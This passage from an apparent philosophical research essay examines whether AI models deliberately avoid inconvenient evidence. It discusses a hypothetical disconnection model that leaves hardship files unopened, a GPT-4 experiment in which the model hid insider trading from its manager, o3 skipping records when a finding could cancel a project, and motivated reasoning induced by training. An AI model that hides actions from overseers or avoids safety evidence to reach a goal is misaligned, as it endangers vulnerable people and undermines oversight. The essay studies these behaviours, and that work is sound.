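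Shkolnikov applies this to an experiment by Scheurer and colleagues in which GPT-4 played an investment manager. It received an insider tip, traded on it and hid this from its manager. Nobody told it to lie, but the prompt supplied the role, the pressure to perform and the fictional market. Changing the model's instructions also greatly changed how often it made the trade. Shkolnikov concludes that the experiment doesn't show that a deceptive objective originated in the model.

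Similarly, if the model's instructions at the utility begin "You are a collections officer who always clears the list", it may leave hardship files unopened because its training texts suggest that such an officer would.

The character view changes who has the motive more than whether there is one. An actor playing a man who dreads his doctor isn't afraid, and his own health doesn't suffer when the character stays home. But when the model's character issues a command to cut off the power, the power really goes off. If the character's goal determines whether the model opens the file, that goal helps explain the ignorance. It doesn't matter much that someone else supplied the goal, since employees get many of their goals from their employers and still act on them. Shkolnikov's definition of deceit allows the objective to come from outside the system. He treats where an objective comes from and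 how it affects behavior as separate questions, and a motive requires only the effect on behavior.

Others assign goals to something smaller than the model. Chalmers ties his quasi-agents to particular conversation threads. A commenter named Simon on the blog pauldfr suspects that people talk of personas because they are mistakenly looking for one set of beliefs and desires that fits the whole model. He would instead assign beliefs and desires to individual agents, roughly one for each conversation. On this view, the utility has a new agent for every account, and their shared training explains why they all leave the file unopened.

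We can partly test whether a goal depends on a role. The utility could give the model the same accounts and the same rule about medical equipment, but call it a collections officer in some runs and a safety auditor in others. If the model skips the files only as a collections officer, the role is supplying the goal or triggering the habit. If it skips them in both roles, the cause is probably something the roles share.

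### Four explanations of the unopened file

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on scheming AI with earlier attempts to teach apes sign language. A chimpanzee called Nim once made 16 signs in a row, repeatedly asking for an orange. Herb Terrace, the psychologist who ran the project, came to wonder whether the apes had only learned that frantic signing brought treats sooner. Summerfield and colleagues criticize other researchers of the time for not stating such mundane explanations, and urge people who study AI to do so.

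The unopened file has two mundane explanations. The model may leave it shut because opening it now takes effort. Or it may do so out of fixed habit, a learned response that no longer depends on how much effort looking takes or what it leads to.

The other two explanations involve a motive. The model may have a current goal, such as completing the disconnection, that biases it against looking where a finding would threaten that goal. It needn't be aiming at ignorance, just as Burke isn't when he merely keeps putting off seeing the doctor. Or the model may intend to stay ignorant, as intentionalists require.

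These explanations predict different results when researchers change one thing and keep everything else the same.

| Test | Friction | Fixed habit | Bias from a current goal | Intention to stay ignorant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the file becomes free | Opens it more often | No change | Still skips it where danger seems likely | Still skips it |
| A ventilator affects only the wording of a letter | No change | No change | Opens it more often | Opens it, unless ignorance has become an end in itself |
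| New instructions make finding households at risk the goal | Opens it if it is now worth the cost | No change | Opens it, especially where danger seems likely | Gives up the aim and opens it |
| A new command reveals the same fact | Uses it if it is cheap | Has no reason to avoid it | Uses it less where danger seems likely | Avoids it too, even at some cost |
| Researchers probe internal states for signs of danger | Need not find any | Need not find any, though a cue may be present | Find signs of danger that make looking less likely | Find these signs and an aim of not knowing |

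The last two explanations are the hardest to tell apart. One way to test between them is to have the hardship file open by itself unless the model issues a command to hide it. A model that is only slow to look would probably see the contents, though it might then explain them away. A model that intended to stay ignorant would have a reason to issue the command.

Changing the goal by instruction also poses a problem. Højmark and colleagues used training documents to teach their models about the grader because a model might disbelieve a statement in its prompt, or recognize it as a test and do what it thinks the tester wants. If the disconnection model opens the file after reading new instructions, it may do so because it has guessed that someone is checking.

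### Why no single result is enough

A habit triggered by a cue can look like a motive. Suppose every account in training carried the line "Entries in this file may require you to stop", and the model learned to skip the file when it saw that line. The utility then replaces the line with "Entries in this file affect only the wording of the letter", and the model starts opening files. This may be only because the cue is gone, even though the model seems to have lost its reason for not looking.

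Rewording the threat or testing the model on new kinds of note could rule out a habit tied to one sentence. But a habit tied to anything that suggests a forced stop is hard to distinguish from a goal. Mallen and Shlegeris treat the difference between rote patterns and goals as a matter of degree.

A model can also calculate payoffs and skip the file without avoiding anything. Suppose it pursues lawful disconnections, counting each as 1, a wrongful disconnection as −1, and stopping as 0. Opening the file turns a −1 into a 0 whenever the file requires a stop. If $q$ is again the chance that it does, and opening the file lowers the payoff by $c$, the advantage of looking is $q - c$.

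If $q$ is 0.01 and $c$ is 0.05, the model skips the file because the expected benefit of searching it is less than $c$. The model has no motive to avoid finding a ventilator, since finding one would prevent a mistake.

Now the utility tells this model that its only goal is to find households at risk, and that each one counts as 20. Looking is worth $20 \times 0.01 - 0.05 = 0.15$ and skipping is worth nothing, so the model opens the file. A model whose goal had biased it against looking would do the same, so we couldn't tell from this result which kind of model the utility has. Under the original goal, though, a note about oxygen that raises $q$ to 0.6 makes the calculating model more inclined to look and the biased one less inclined.

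A different calculating model might count wrongful disconnections as successes, so a finding could only leave it worse off. It would leave the file shut because of what it might find there. If it really pursues disconnections and this calculation controls its commands, it is more like Moody-Adams's banker than like someone saving effort.

Asking the model why it didn't look can't settle whether the motive was its own. Shkolnikov illustrates the problem with a guessing game in which a model must secretly choose a number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE". Suppose the program always picks the most probable token until someone asks for the number, and only then picks at random according to the probabilities. The model is in the same state in every game until it answers, so if it answers 7 in one game and 3 in another, it can't have chosen those different numbers beforehand. Likewise, if the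 disconnection model later writes that it was afraid of having to stop, it may be producing that reason only when asked.

A probe of the model's internal states can find information that the model doesn't use. A probe is a program, like Bottman and Oblomkov's classifier, that reads some fact from a network's internal activity. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a small language model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Probes could tell whether each square was black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. But a powerful enough probe could have recovered the list of moves from the network's activity and computed the board from it. To test whether the model used the board information, the researchers edited the activity to represent a different board, and the model's predicted moves changed to match.

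A probe that detects danger in the disconnection model might similarly be responding to the word "oxygen", with the link to illness made by the probe rather than the model. Deleting the pattern the probe reads would help settle this. If a representation of danger was keeping the model from looking, the model should then open the file more often.

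## What have experiments on models found?

The utility and its disconnection model are invented, but researchers have begun to let real models choose whether to look. These tests are based on a game that economists have people play for small sums of money.

### Six dollars or five

The game comes from *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007). One person chooses between option A, which pays her $6, and option B, which pays her $5. One of the options also gives a stranger $5, and the other gives him $1. A coin flip has already decided which is which, and she can find out for free by clicking a button. Their interests conflict if B is the option that gives the stranger $5.

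When the experimenters told people that A would hurt the stranger, 74% gave up the dollar. When people had to click to find out, only 37% of those whose choice of A would hurt the stranger gave it up, according to figures reprinted by Larson and Capra (2009) in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*. Grossman and Hua (2025) report in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* that 44% of participants never looked. So many people seem to be generous when they know the facts but prefer not to know them.

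Friction might explain some of the ignorance, since clicking takes a little effort and delays the payment. Not clicking is also inaction, and people judge harmful inaction less harshly than harmful action. Larson and Capra removed these differences by making each person open one of two folders, which took the same time and effort. One folder revealed the stranger's payoffs and the other didn't. Even so, 53% opened the one that didn't. When interests conflicted, 22% made the generous choice, compared with 78% of those who knew the payoffs from the start.

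Only 27 people made decisions in that study, and the original numbers are unreliable too. Among the people in the 2007 experiment who didn't look, everyone chose A when interests conflicted, but only 67% did when interests coincided. They couldn't know which situation they were in, so the difference must be due to chance. Those who chose B without looking gave up a dollar even though B was no more likely than A to help the stranger, so some of them may not have been paying attention.

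Grossman and Hua collected figures from 14 experiments covered by the meta-analysis *Ignorance by Choice* (2023). Overall, 45% of people stayed ignorant, with the share ranging from 16% to 73% across experiments. Another experiment they describe found that far fewer people stay ignorant if they have to choose actively, and fewer still if the payoffs appear by default, which suggests that friction or inattention plays a part. But when ignorance is the default, people readily click to see the payoffs if ignorance wouldn't excuse a selfish choice. This is the best evidence of a motive for staying ignorant, because the click takes the same effort either way. Grossman and Hua still think that inattention and short-sighted reasoning may explain a sizable part of the ignorance.

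A person playing this game can learn that the stranger will get $1 and still take the $6, but then she has to think of herself as someone who did that knowingly. It's unclear whether a language model has a self-image to protect. Hua (2026) registered a study, *Moral Decision-Making Without Self-Image*, that puts a language model in the game to test whether avoidance can arise without a self-image. The registration, last updated in April 2026, gives the design but no results.

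### Nine hundred decisions to launch

The SAFE benchmark makes explicit what a model can lose by looking at safety evidence and by knowing what it shows. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, Tafveez (2026) gives a model a professional role, such as a clinical director who must decide whether to launch an AI system for emergency triage. A successful launch earns 100 points, a launch that fails loses 150, and a delayed or cancelled launch earns nothing. Before deciding, the model may inspect a safety report.

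The prompt gives the chance that the report contains an issue (10%, 40% or 70%), how serious such issues have been in the past, and how many points the model loses by inspecting (0, 10, 30 or 60). In a fifth version, asking for the report may instead lead to a mandatory review and cancellation of the project. The model answers INSPECT or SKIP and gives a few sentences of reasoning. If it inspects, it receives the finding and chooses whether to halt, launch, or launch with a partial fix.

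With five fields of work and three ways of presenting the evidence, there are 900 scenarios. Tafveez ran each one five times on four models. These are the inspection rates when the prompt offered a named report:

| Model | Overall | Negligible issues | Severe issues | 10% chance of an issue | 70% chance of an issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 96% | 85% | near 100% | near 100% | near 100% |
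| Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 51% | 98% | 60% | 81% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68% | 39% | near 100% | 60% | 74% |
| o3 | 48% | 15% | 89% | 40% | 53% |

If these models generally avoided unwelcome findings, we would expect the opposite pattern. Severe issues are the ones that would stop a launch, and raising the chance of an issue from 10% to 70% makes an unwelcome finding seven times as likely. This is similar to putting an oxygen delivery on a customer's account, and the models looked more often, not less. (o3 inspected slightly less at 70% than at 40%, but still more than at 10%.)

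But SAFE also gave the models a reason to look. They could lose 150 points for missing a problem, whereas the disconnection model lost nothing by cutting off someone on a ventilator. SAFE therefore doesn't test the situation in which a model would benefit most from avoidance, where finding something can only leave it worse off. The severity levels also differ in more than severity. The most severe issue is a bias against a protected group, which brings legal trouble as well as harm, and the models may have been responding to the legal trouble.

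### When does looking pay?

A model might also skip the report because it isn't worth the price. Let $q$ be the chance that the report contains an issue and $k$ the cost of inspecting it. Suppose that an undetected issue always makes the launch fail and that a detected one always leads to a halt. Then the average payoffs are

$$\text{skip: } 100(1-q) - 150q = 100 - 250q \qquad \text{inspect: } 100(1-q) - k$$

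Inspecting is better by $150q - k$, so it is worthwhile when $150q$ is greater than the cost, $k$. This is the utility's formula when the charge for a wrongful disconnection is 2.5 times what a disconnection earns.

When the chance of an issue is 10%, 40% or 70%, $150q$ is 15, 60 or 105 points. A report is therefore always worth inspecting if doing so uses 0 or 10 points. If it uses 30 points, the report is worth inspecting unless the chance of an issue is only 10%. If it uses 60, the report is worth inspecting only when the chance is 70%, and inspecting breaks even at 40%. A model that skips a 60-point report with a 10% chance of an issue may just be saving points.

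These calculations don't fit minor issues. The negligible issue is a mislabeled setting that affects nobody and needs no fix before launch. Suppose an undetected issue makes the launch fail with probability $f$. Launching despite the issue then earns $100 - 250f$ on average, which is better than halting whenever $f$ is below 0.4. A model that wants points would then launch whatever was in the report, so the report wouldn't help it score higher. SAFE doesn't state $f$, and the models have to guess it from the description of past issues.

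The results look roughly like those of a model making such guesses. Most of the rise in inspection comes between the second and third levels of severity. At the second level, a small calibration error affects about 2% of cases and can wait for a patch. At the third, accuracy drops in about 15% of cases and the fix takes weeks. $f$ plausibly passes 0.4 between these levels. When the models found one of the two most serious issues, they halted the launch in 88% to 100% of cases, so the assumption that a finding leads to a halt is also close to true.

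This makes one of Tafveez's conclusions less convincing. Tafveez thinks that probability has surprisingly little influence, since the models keep talking about expected value and yet their inspection rates change by at most 21 percentage points. But the rates of a model that maximized expected value perfectly wouldn't change much more. Suppose $f$ is 1 at the two higher levels of severity and below 0.4 at the others. Going from a 10% to a 70% chance would then change the right decision only at the two higher levels, and only when the report loses 30 or 60 points. That is 4 of the 16 combinations of severity and penalty, or 25 percentage points. If we include the procedural version and assume that the right decision there stays the same, the change is 20 percentage points.

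The similar totals don't show that the models looked in the right cases. Tafveez also took scenarios where a model had skipped the report and changed one thing at a time. The models inspected the report in 91% to 100% of these cases when it was free, and in 79% to 100% when the issue was more severe. Raising the chance of an issue to 70% had less effect, changing 9% of o3's decisions, 19% of GPT-5.5's, 30% of Sonnet's and 66% of Opus's. Many of the skipped reports probably concerned minor issues, whose likelihood shouldn't matter much.

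The effect of removing the cost supports friction as the explanation and counts against a fixed habit. General avoidance also looks unlikely for severe issues. Inspecting is arithmetically the better choice in nine of the twelve combinations of probability and points cost, with one tie, and even o3 inspected 89% of the time.

### What a finding would cost

Another of Tafveez's experiments bears more directly on whether a model avoids what it might learn. Tafveez wrote six versions of each of 50 scenarios in which the model could review old project records. Reviewing the records either was free or deducted 60 points. Concerns found in the records had no automatic consequences, had to be fixed before launch, or had to be fixed before launch with a warning that fixing them might delay or cancel the project.

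In the procedural version of the main benchmark, asking for the report triggers the review that may end the project, whatever the report contains, so the model faces friction. In the six-version experiment, the duty and the possible cancellation apply only if the model reviews the records *and finds actionable concerns*, so it faces inconvenience in Wieland's sense.

| Condition | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | o3 |
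|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free, findings have no automatic consequences | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 60 points, findings have no automatic consequences | 72% | 32% | 33% | 18% |
| Free, findings must be fixed and may cancel the project | 100% | 90% | 100% | 40% |

The 50 scenarios included some that the models had been inclined to skip, so these rates don't show how often models skip in general. The differences between the rows are more informative. Deducting 60 points for a review reduced inspection in every model, and some of that reduction was sensible, since a review often isn't worth 60 points.

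For GPT-5.5 and Opus, whether a finding would be inconvenient made no difference when looking lost them no points. When looking lost them 60 points, a duty to fix problems made them look more often, raising GPT-5.5's rate from 33% to 47% and Opus's from 72% to 92%. Adding the warning about cancellation brought the rates to 55% and 96%. Tafveez suggests that talk of duties makes the review seem like a required procedure. The procedural version of the main benchmark fits this suggestion, because these two models and Sonnet nearly always asked for the report there, even though asking put the project at risk.

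Tafveez concludes that the experiment weakens the idea of strategic ignorance, roughly what we have been calling affected ignorance. On this view, the models respond to the price of looking and to threats to their payoff, and generally aren't avoiding the duty that comes with knowing. That seems right for GPT-5.5 and Opus. Sonnet is a marginal case, since its rate fell only from 100% to 90%, and rose back to 96% when Tafveez kept the duty but dropped the warning.

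The conclusion doesn't follow for o3. Its rate fell to 40% with the warning and was 86% with the duty alone, so Tafveez is right that the duty wasn't the main deterrent. But the threat to o3's payoff also depended on what it found. Moody-Adams's banker avoids the knowledge because of what would follow from it, whether she fears her duty to stop or the loss of the profits.

### Was o3 avoiding the truth?

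o3 stopped looking once findings could cancel the project, even when looking took no extra effort, so friction can't explain the change. A fixed habit can't explain it either, because o3 reviewed the records every time when findings had no automatic consequences. Tafveez also reran 25 cases that o3 had skipped when it had a duty to fix problems, this time without that duty. o3 looked in 64% of them. With the same change, GPT-5.5 looked in none of its 23 cases and Sonnet looked in 8% of its 25. So o3 behaved as we would expect if a current goal kept it from looking, or if it intended to stay ignorant.

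A model could also reach this result by calculating. Suppose there is a 40% chance of a minor issue that would make the launch fail one time in ten. Skipping the records earns $100 - 250 \times 0.4 \times 0.1 = 90$ points on average. If reading the records carries no penalty and the model can ignore what it finds, reading them doesn't lower its average score. But if every finding cancels the project, reading them earns only 60 points on average, so a model that maximizes average points should skip them.

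This calculation is compatible with a motive, because if o3 reasoned this way, it left the records unread because of what they might contain. Leaving them unread also made sense for earning points. Results for severe issues would be more informative. In those cases, a model that wants points should still read free records, because a cancelled launch is better than a failed one. If o3 skipped those records too, the prospect of bad news would be distorting its inquiry in a way that worked against its own goal. The 40% figure combines low, medium and high severity, so we can't tell from it whether this happened.

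o3 also usually acts on what it learns, which matters because a model that ignored its findings would have little to gain from avoiding them. It halted in 71% of the cases it inspected, compared with 53% for Opus. This comparison makes o3 look more cautious than it is, because Opus inspected nearly everything, including trivial issues that gave it no reason to halt.

One sentence about delay or cancellation accounted for most of the difference in o3's behavior, but o3 may have been responding to the word "cancel" rather than to the consequence. Tafveez could test this with minor issues by comparing scenarios in which 10% and 70% of reviews find something. The word is the same in both scenarios, but the consequence should deter o3 more when a review is more likely to find something.

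There is little evidence about whether o3 intended to stay ignorant. Tafveez had another model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, sort the reasons that the models gave. It put 99% to 100% of the reasons for skipping in the main benchmark under expected value and none under strategic ignorance. Tafveez warns that the sorting rules favored expected value, which is true for the reasons for inspecting, but the printed rules for skipping check for strategic ignorance first. A more serious problem is that in most of the main benchmark's prompts, a finding triggered no duty or cancellation, so the models had little reason to say that they would rather not know.

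The stated reasons also leave out things that affected the decision. When Tafveez replaced a loose collection of records with a named report, the models changed 48% to 80% of selected decisions to skip, but mentioned the change in only 20% to 68% of their new explanations. Tafveez acknowledges that the explanations could leave out a motive in the same way.

### Trained toward a choice, then told not to make it

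In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) studied how a model handles a consideration that goes against its training. They had Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small language model, write out its reasoning before answering. The model wrote 16 responses to each training question and was then trained toward the highest-scoring one and away from the lowest-scoring one. In one experiment, the score rewarded compliance with harmful requests. In four others, it rewarded a particular kind of choice, such as taking a smaller payment now over a larger one later.

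The researchers then gave the trained model new questions, along with principles that called for the opposite behavior. Over ten rounds of training, the model followed these principles less and less. Its reasoning also got worse. In one case, it argued that writing a racist essay would be good for society because the essay would anger people and lead them to fight racism.

Howe and Carroll call reasoning motivated when the reasoner works toward a desired outcome, for instance by playing down the reasons against it. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to score the reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated), and the scores rose in all five experiments. They ran each experiment only once, but the choice experiments came in opposite pairs. For example, one model was trained to play safe and another to take risks, and each found excuses for doing what it had been trained to do. The bias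 therefore depended on the training and not just on the kind of question.

One of the researchers checked the scores by rating 50 cases from the model trained to take the immediate payment. The two ratings were identical in 27 cases and within one point in 46. If we count scores of 1 and 2 as genuine and the rest as motivated, Cohen's kappa is 0.80, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

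But the agreement between Gemini and the researcher doesn't show that either detected a motive. Gemini was given the principles as well as the reasoning, so it could identify when the model was defending a violation. If it scored every such defense as motivated, its scores would rise as violations became more common, which is the pattern observed. The researcher could have made the same mistake. Comparing violations from early and late in training would help show whether the reasoning behind them got worse.

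The prompts may have encouraged excuses too. In the choice experiments, the model had to say which answer it thought was correct before going through the principles, so it had already committed to a position. When Howe and Carroll instead told it to follow the principles directly, motivated reasoning usually still increased, though less smoothly.

Even if the judge is right that the reasoning serves a conclusion, that doesn't explain why the model reasoned toward that conclusion. A student who has to defend a motion in a debate plays down every objection, and a reader might give her speech a 5, but she may not care whether the motion is true. Similarly, training may have made one answer so likely that Llama produced the kind of text that leads up to it, without anything we could call wanting that answer.

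Researchers could learn more by replacing the model's reasoning with a fair discussion that favors the other option, then letting the model answer. If it still took the immediate payment, its own reasoning probably didn't cause that choice, and a fixed habit would be the simpler explanation. If its answer changed, the biased reasoning probably helped cause its choices, as Mele's account of self-deception requires. For the bias to be motivated, there would also have to be a goal behind it.

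The experiment leaves open whether the model had a fixed habit or a goal it acquired in training. New instructions had less and less effect on it, as we'd expect of a fixed habit, but they might also have failed to replace such a goal. In either case, the principles were in the model's input the whole time, so it wasn't refusing to look. It was closer to Lynch's self-deceiver, who argues with the evidence, than to Burke. Motivated reasoning of this kind can also mislead other models that are supposed to check it.

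### Do the cues that bias people bias models?

Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, tested ten models with methods psychologists use to bias people's reasoning. They repeated four studies of American political opinion. In one of the original studies, people read about an energy law and which politicians supported it. People who were told they would later have to justify their party affiliation moved toward their party's position. Telling people they would have to justify their opinion of the law made no difference.

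Pate and colleagues compared the models' average answers with people's across the conditions of each study. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the conditions fall in the same order for both and −1 if the orders are opposite. The highest value for opinions was 0.53, for GPT-4o mini in the energy study, and most were much lower. In one study, giving some of the models demographic profiles didn't produce the human pattern either.

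Many of the comparisons are missing because the models often declined to give an opinion. Only three of the ten models answered enough questions in all four studies, and Claude Haiku 4.5 didn't answer enough in any of them. For several models, the number of missing answers depended on the cues, so the remaining answers may not be representative.

These results count against the idea that models copy human motivated reasoning whenever they are given the right prompt, but they show little about motives a model might have for other reasons. Reminding someone of her party biases her because she wants to side with it. A model without that attachment has no reason to respond, just as the men in Kunda's study had no reason to doubt an article about a danger to women. o3 did respond in Tafveez's experiment, where the threat was to the goal the prompt had given it.

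### Information that models have but don't use

A model may also have the relevant information and fail to act on it. Two of the political studies by Pate and colleagues suggest that this happens, though only from what the models wrote. The models rated the arguments for and against a policy and then gave their own opinion. When people rated the supporting arguments as stronger, they also tended to support the policy more, with a tau of 0.79 in one study and 0.90 in the other. The values were 0.67 and 0.66 for o3-mini, the most consistent model across both studies, and 0.53 and 0.39 for GPT-4o mini. The models wrote out their assessments of the arguments, but these had less influence on their opinions than people's assessments had on theirs.

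When Tafveez increased the probability of an issue, Sonnet mentioned the higher probability in 92% to 97% of its explanations but changed its decision in only 30% of cases. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model can consider a probability and correctly conclude that it doesn't matter. For example, a 70% chance of finding a mislabeled setting doesn't justify spending 60 points.

Neither result shows what the models represented internally. Bottman and Oblomkov's classifier is better evidence of that, since it could still distinguish the logic puzzles after the models had started bluffing. *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (Lee, 2025) describes only one conversation, in which a model analyzed other companies but wouldn't analyze its own provider, and this can't show what the model knew.

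Researchers can more easily show that a model fails to use information than that it has a motive for not using it. To show a motive, they would have to find the pattern that represents a fact, then show that the model uses that pattern when the fact is harmless and disregards it when the fact is inconvenient.

### The missing training history

None of the studies covered here traces a model's avoidance of evidence to a known history of rewards. Tafveez tested finished models, so even if o3 was avoiding unwelcome findings, we don't know whether training had ever penalized it for finding something. Højmark and colleagues found that o3 grew more dependent on beliefs about the grader. This might have made it sensitive to threats to its score, but that connection is a guess, and they tested unreleased versions in a different situation.

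In some experiments researchers do know the rewards, but those experiments studied different behavior. Howe and Carroll rewarded models for giving particular answers, not for failing to look. Sin and colleagues knew why their models stopped searching too soon, but the models had nothing unwelcome to find under the cups.

Researchers could combine the two approaches by training two copies of one model on launch decisions like Tafveez's until both skipped reports equally often. The first copy would learn to skip them because of inconvenience (a serious finding stops the launch), and the second because of friction (opening a report loses points). The researchers could then tell both copies that opening reports carries no penalty but a serious finding still stops the launch, and later that findings no longer stop the launch but opening a report loses points. If the first copy started opening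 reports only when findings couldn't stop the launch, and the second only when there was no penalty for opening them, the researchers would have traced the first copy's avoidance to inconvenience and the second's to friction. If neither copy changed, training would have left both with a habit.

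## If the model has no motive, is anyone to blame for its ignorance?

A clerk who left hardship files unopened because he dreaded having to stop disconnections seems to deserve more blame than one who never got around to reading them. If the disconnection model has a motive for not looking, we have to ask whether it is like the first clerk. If training merely caused its inattention, there may be nothing in the model to blame, and we have to look at the people who built and deployed it.

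Lynch considers willful ignorance more blameworthy than self-deception, partly because only the willfully ignorant can be fully aware of what they are doing, and partly because we usually blame people more for what they do on purpose. He compares a self-deceiver to a careless driver who causes an accident, for whom we feel some pity as well as contempt. Lynch expects us to judge Speer more harshly for refusing to find out about the extermination of the Jews than for persuading himself that it wasn't happening.

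This is only a general tendency. Deceiving yourself about something serious may be worse than refusing to learn something minor, and Burke may be entitled to stay away from his doctor. The ranking also covers only people who want or fear something, so a model with no motive has no place in it. The model's closest human counterpart is Smith's doctor, who was negligent but had no wish to be ignorant. Even that comparison is doubtful, because the doctor presumably accepts that he ought to read his journal, while a model can recite the utility's rule about medical equipment without accepting it in any comparable sense.

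Freedman thinks willfulness is enough to make ignorance culpable, but not necessary. Someone who has never considered a fact can still be to blame for not knowing it, if she could easily find it out and benefits at others' expense. Freedman compares such benefits to winnings from cheating at cards. Her theory concerns social groups, so it doesn't cover the model, but one could extend it to the utility's managers. They profit from the disconnections, the residents bear the harm, and anyone with access to the command log could count how many hardship files the model has opened.

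Freedman also allows for excuses, including upbringing. Jane is 17, grew up in a Ku Klux Klan community, and believes what everyone around her believes about race. Freedman thinks she is arguably less culpable than her parents. If so, the model has at least as good an excuse, because training gave it the habit and nothing since then has challenged it.

### What volitionists require

Philosophers who ask when we are to blame for our ignorance fall mainly into two camps. *Ethics of ignorance* (Wieland, 2020) defines volitionists as those who hold that we are to blame only if we were aware that we had to inform ourselves better, and attributionists as those who hold that we are to blame whenever our ignorance is due to a lack of moral concern.

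The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) illustrates the volitionist argument with the case of John, who works at a fitness center. He presses a button he thinks is a light switch, but it starts a treadmill Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. On this argument, because John didn't know what the button did, he is to blame only if he is to blame for not knowing. Perhaps he threw away the operating booklet without reading it. But if he didn't realize he ought to read it, we have to look for an earlier choice that explains that ignorance, and so on. The search ends only when we find something John did while consciously believing it was wrong, all things considered, and if he never did such a thing, he is blameless.

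Suppose the model writes in its working notes that it ought to open the hardship file, and then disconnects the home without opening it. If the notes express something the model believes, this would come close to what volitionists require. Otherwise we have to look back to its training, which was a series of attempts and gradient updates. The model didn't perform the updates, and nothing in the story suggests that it knew during the attempts that it was wrong to skip the file. So volitionists would acquit it. But they would also acquit many people, since few of us do wrong while consciously believing that we shouldn't. Most philosophers in the debate take this as a sign that the argument is wrong somewhere.

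### Could the model have known better?

Some of them reply that a person can be to blame for what she should and could have known, even if she was unaware that anything was wrong. In an example from George Sher, Alessandra leaves her dog in a hot van while she collects her children from school. The errand usually takes a few minutes, but this time a dispute keeps her for hours, and she forgets the dog, which collapses from the heat. Most of us would still blame her, even though she bears the dog no ill will and never decided to take a risk with it.

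The model should have opened the file, and in one sense it could have, because it opens billing files with the same kind of command. But Sher says that a person could have remembered something only if she would have remembered it in an appropriate range of similar situations. If training has cut the model's chance of looking to 1%, it would look in hardly any similar situations. By Sher's test, the training that caused the failure may also have removed the ability that would make the failure blameworthy. Neil Levy objects to theories like Sher's on the grounds that we can't reasonably expect someone to do what happens only by chance. His objection applies almost literally to a model that picks each command at random, according to the probabilities it has learned.

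A low rate of success doesn't always show inability, though. A man who never forgets a football match may forget his sister's birthday every year because he doesn't much care about it. To know whether the model is more like him or like someone with a bad memory, we need to know whether its inattention comes from a lack of concern.

### Is not looking a lack of concern?

There is a reasonable case that it does. Attributionists don't require people to know that they are doing wrong. An ancient slaveholder who beats a slave shows a lack of regard for him, even if she has never wondered whether slavery is permissible. Attributionists also don't care much how people came to have their attitudes, so they wouldn't accept Jane's upbringing or the model's training as much of an excuse. Angela Smith extends the view to lapses of awareness, such as forgetting a friend's birthday, which can reveal how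 little the friend matters to us. If a clerk read every billing file carefully and never opened a hardship file, we would probably say that he didn't care about sick people, without first asking whether he had planned it.

One objection is that most attributionists require people to know the relevant facts. The slaveholder knows that she is hurting someone, but the model may not know that anyone in the house is ill. This objection isn't decisive, because the model may represent that it is about to cut off a home without having read the file. Knowingly taking that risk could show how little the residents matter to it.

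A more serious problem is that having no concern isn't the same as showing too little of it. A storm that brings down a power line has no concern for anyone, and nobody blames the storm. Smith argues that a lapse deserves blame only if it is rationally connected to a person's judgments about what matters, not merely caused by something in her psychology. By this standard, the model would have to weigh the residents' safety and give it too little weight, but a model with a single number for its chance of looking doesn't weigh anything.

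A more complicated model might meet Smith's standard. To help find out, we could paste the hardship file into its input, as in the test based on Aquinas's hunter. If the model disconnects the home even though its input contains the word "ventilator", and we can rule out that it failed to understand, it gives the resident's safety little or no weight. If it stops, even when its instructions don't mention the rule about medical equipment, the resident's safety has some influence on what it does, so indifference would be a less plausible explanation for the unopened files. Trained inattention could therefore be a symptom of a lack of concern, though not the lack itself, and only in a model that has something like concern to begin with.

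### Can a model deserve blame?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two relevant kinds of responsibility. Attributability means that an action reflects a person's own values. Accountability means that she deserves some negative reaction for it, partly because we could reasonably have expected her to do better.

A model might be responsible in the sense of attributability. If it avoided files because it had a stable goal of completing disconnections, we might call it ruthless, and that would correctly explain why it acted as it did. Accountability is much harder to establish. The model would need enough control over whether it looks, and our reaction would presumably have to matter to it in some way. When we blame a person, she can feel guilty and resolve to change. A model can write an apology, but that isn't evidence of guilt if it would write one whenever a customer complained.

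We could penalize the model. *A Framework for Blaming Willful Ignorance* (Kirfel, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2025) cites Sarin and Cushman's proposal that people punish negligence because punishment may make the offender more likely to remember automatically what he needs to remember next time. Further training with a penalty for wrongful disconnections could have the same effect on the model. But the utility would be correcting the model as a mechanic adjusts a faulty brake, and the correction would work whether or not the model deserved it.

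### The chief executive's excuse

Human developers can clearly deserve blame, and the law already has a way to deal with people who arrange not to know. Sarch explains that if ignorance were always an excuse, people could profit from a crime and avoid conviction by making sure they never learned the crucial fact.

Courts usually justify treating willful ignorance as knowledge by an *equal culpability thesis*. Its simplest form concerns two people who commit the same act in the same circumstances, except that one knows the crucial fact and the other is willfully ignorant of it. According to the thesis, the ignorant one is at least as culpable. The chief executive of CarCo, who turned down an investigation into the emissions tests, would then be as culpable as an executive who had known of the fraud and let it continue.

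Sarch thinks this is true of some willfully ignorant people but not all. On his restricted version of the thesis, the ignorant person must also have violated a duty to inform himself, and done so culpably enough to be as blameworthy as someone who acted knowingly. In *Knowledge by any other name*, Child (2021) notes that other considerations can outweigh this duty, such as when investigating would be unduly harmful or costly. CarCo's chief has no such excuse, since he just preferred to spend the money on a headquarters.

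### Three developers

Suppose Ines wrote the reward for the disconnection model and foresaw that it would discourage the model from looking. She doesn't know which homes have ventilators, but if the model handles enough accounts, she can be practically certain that it will eventually cut off someone who depends on one. We don't need an equal culpability thesis to blame her, because she knew what mattered. She is more to blame if she wanted the model to stay ignorant, but she would be seriously to blame even if she only accepted its ignorance to keep the reward simple.

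Her employer may be to blame too. Sarch argues that when employees culpably keep others in a company ignorant, the law may treat the company as having the missing knowledge. He has human colleagues in mind, but it would be strange if a company could avoid this rule by giving the work to software and keeping the software ignorant instead.

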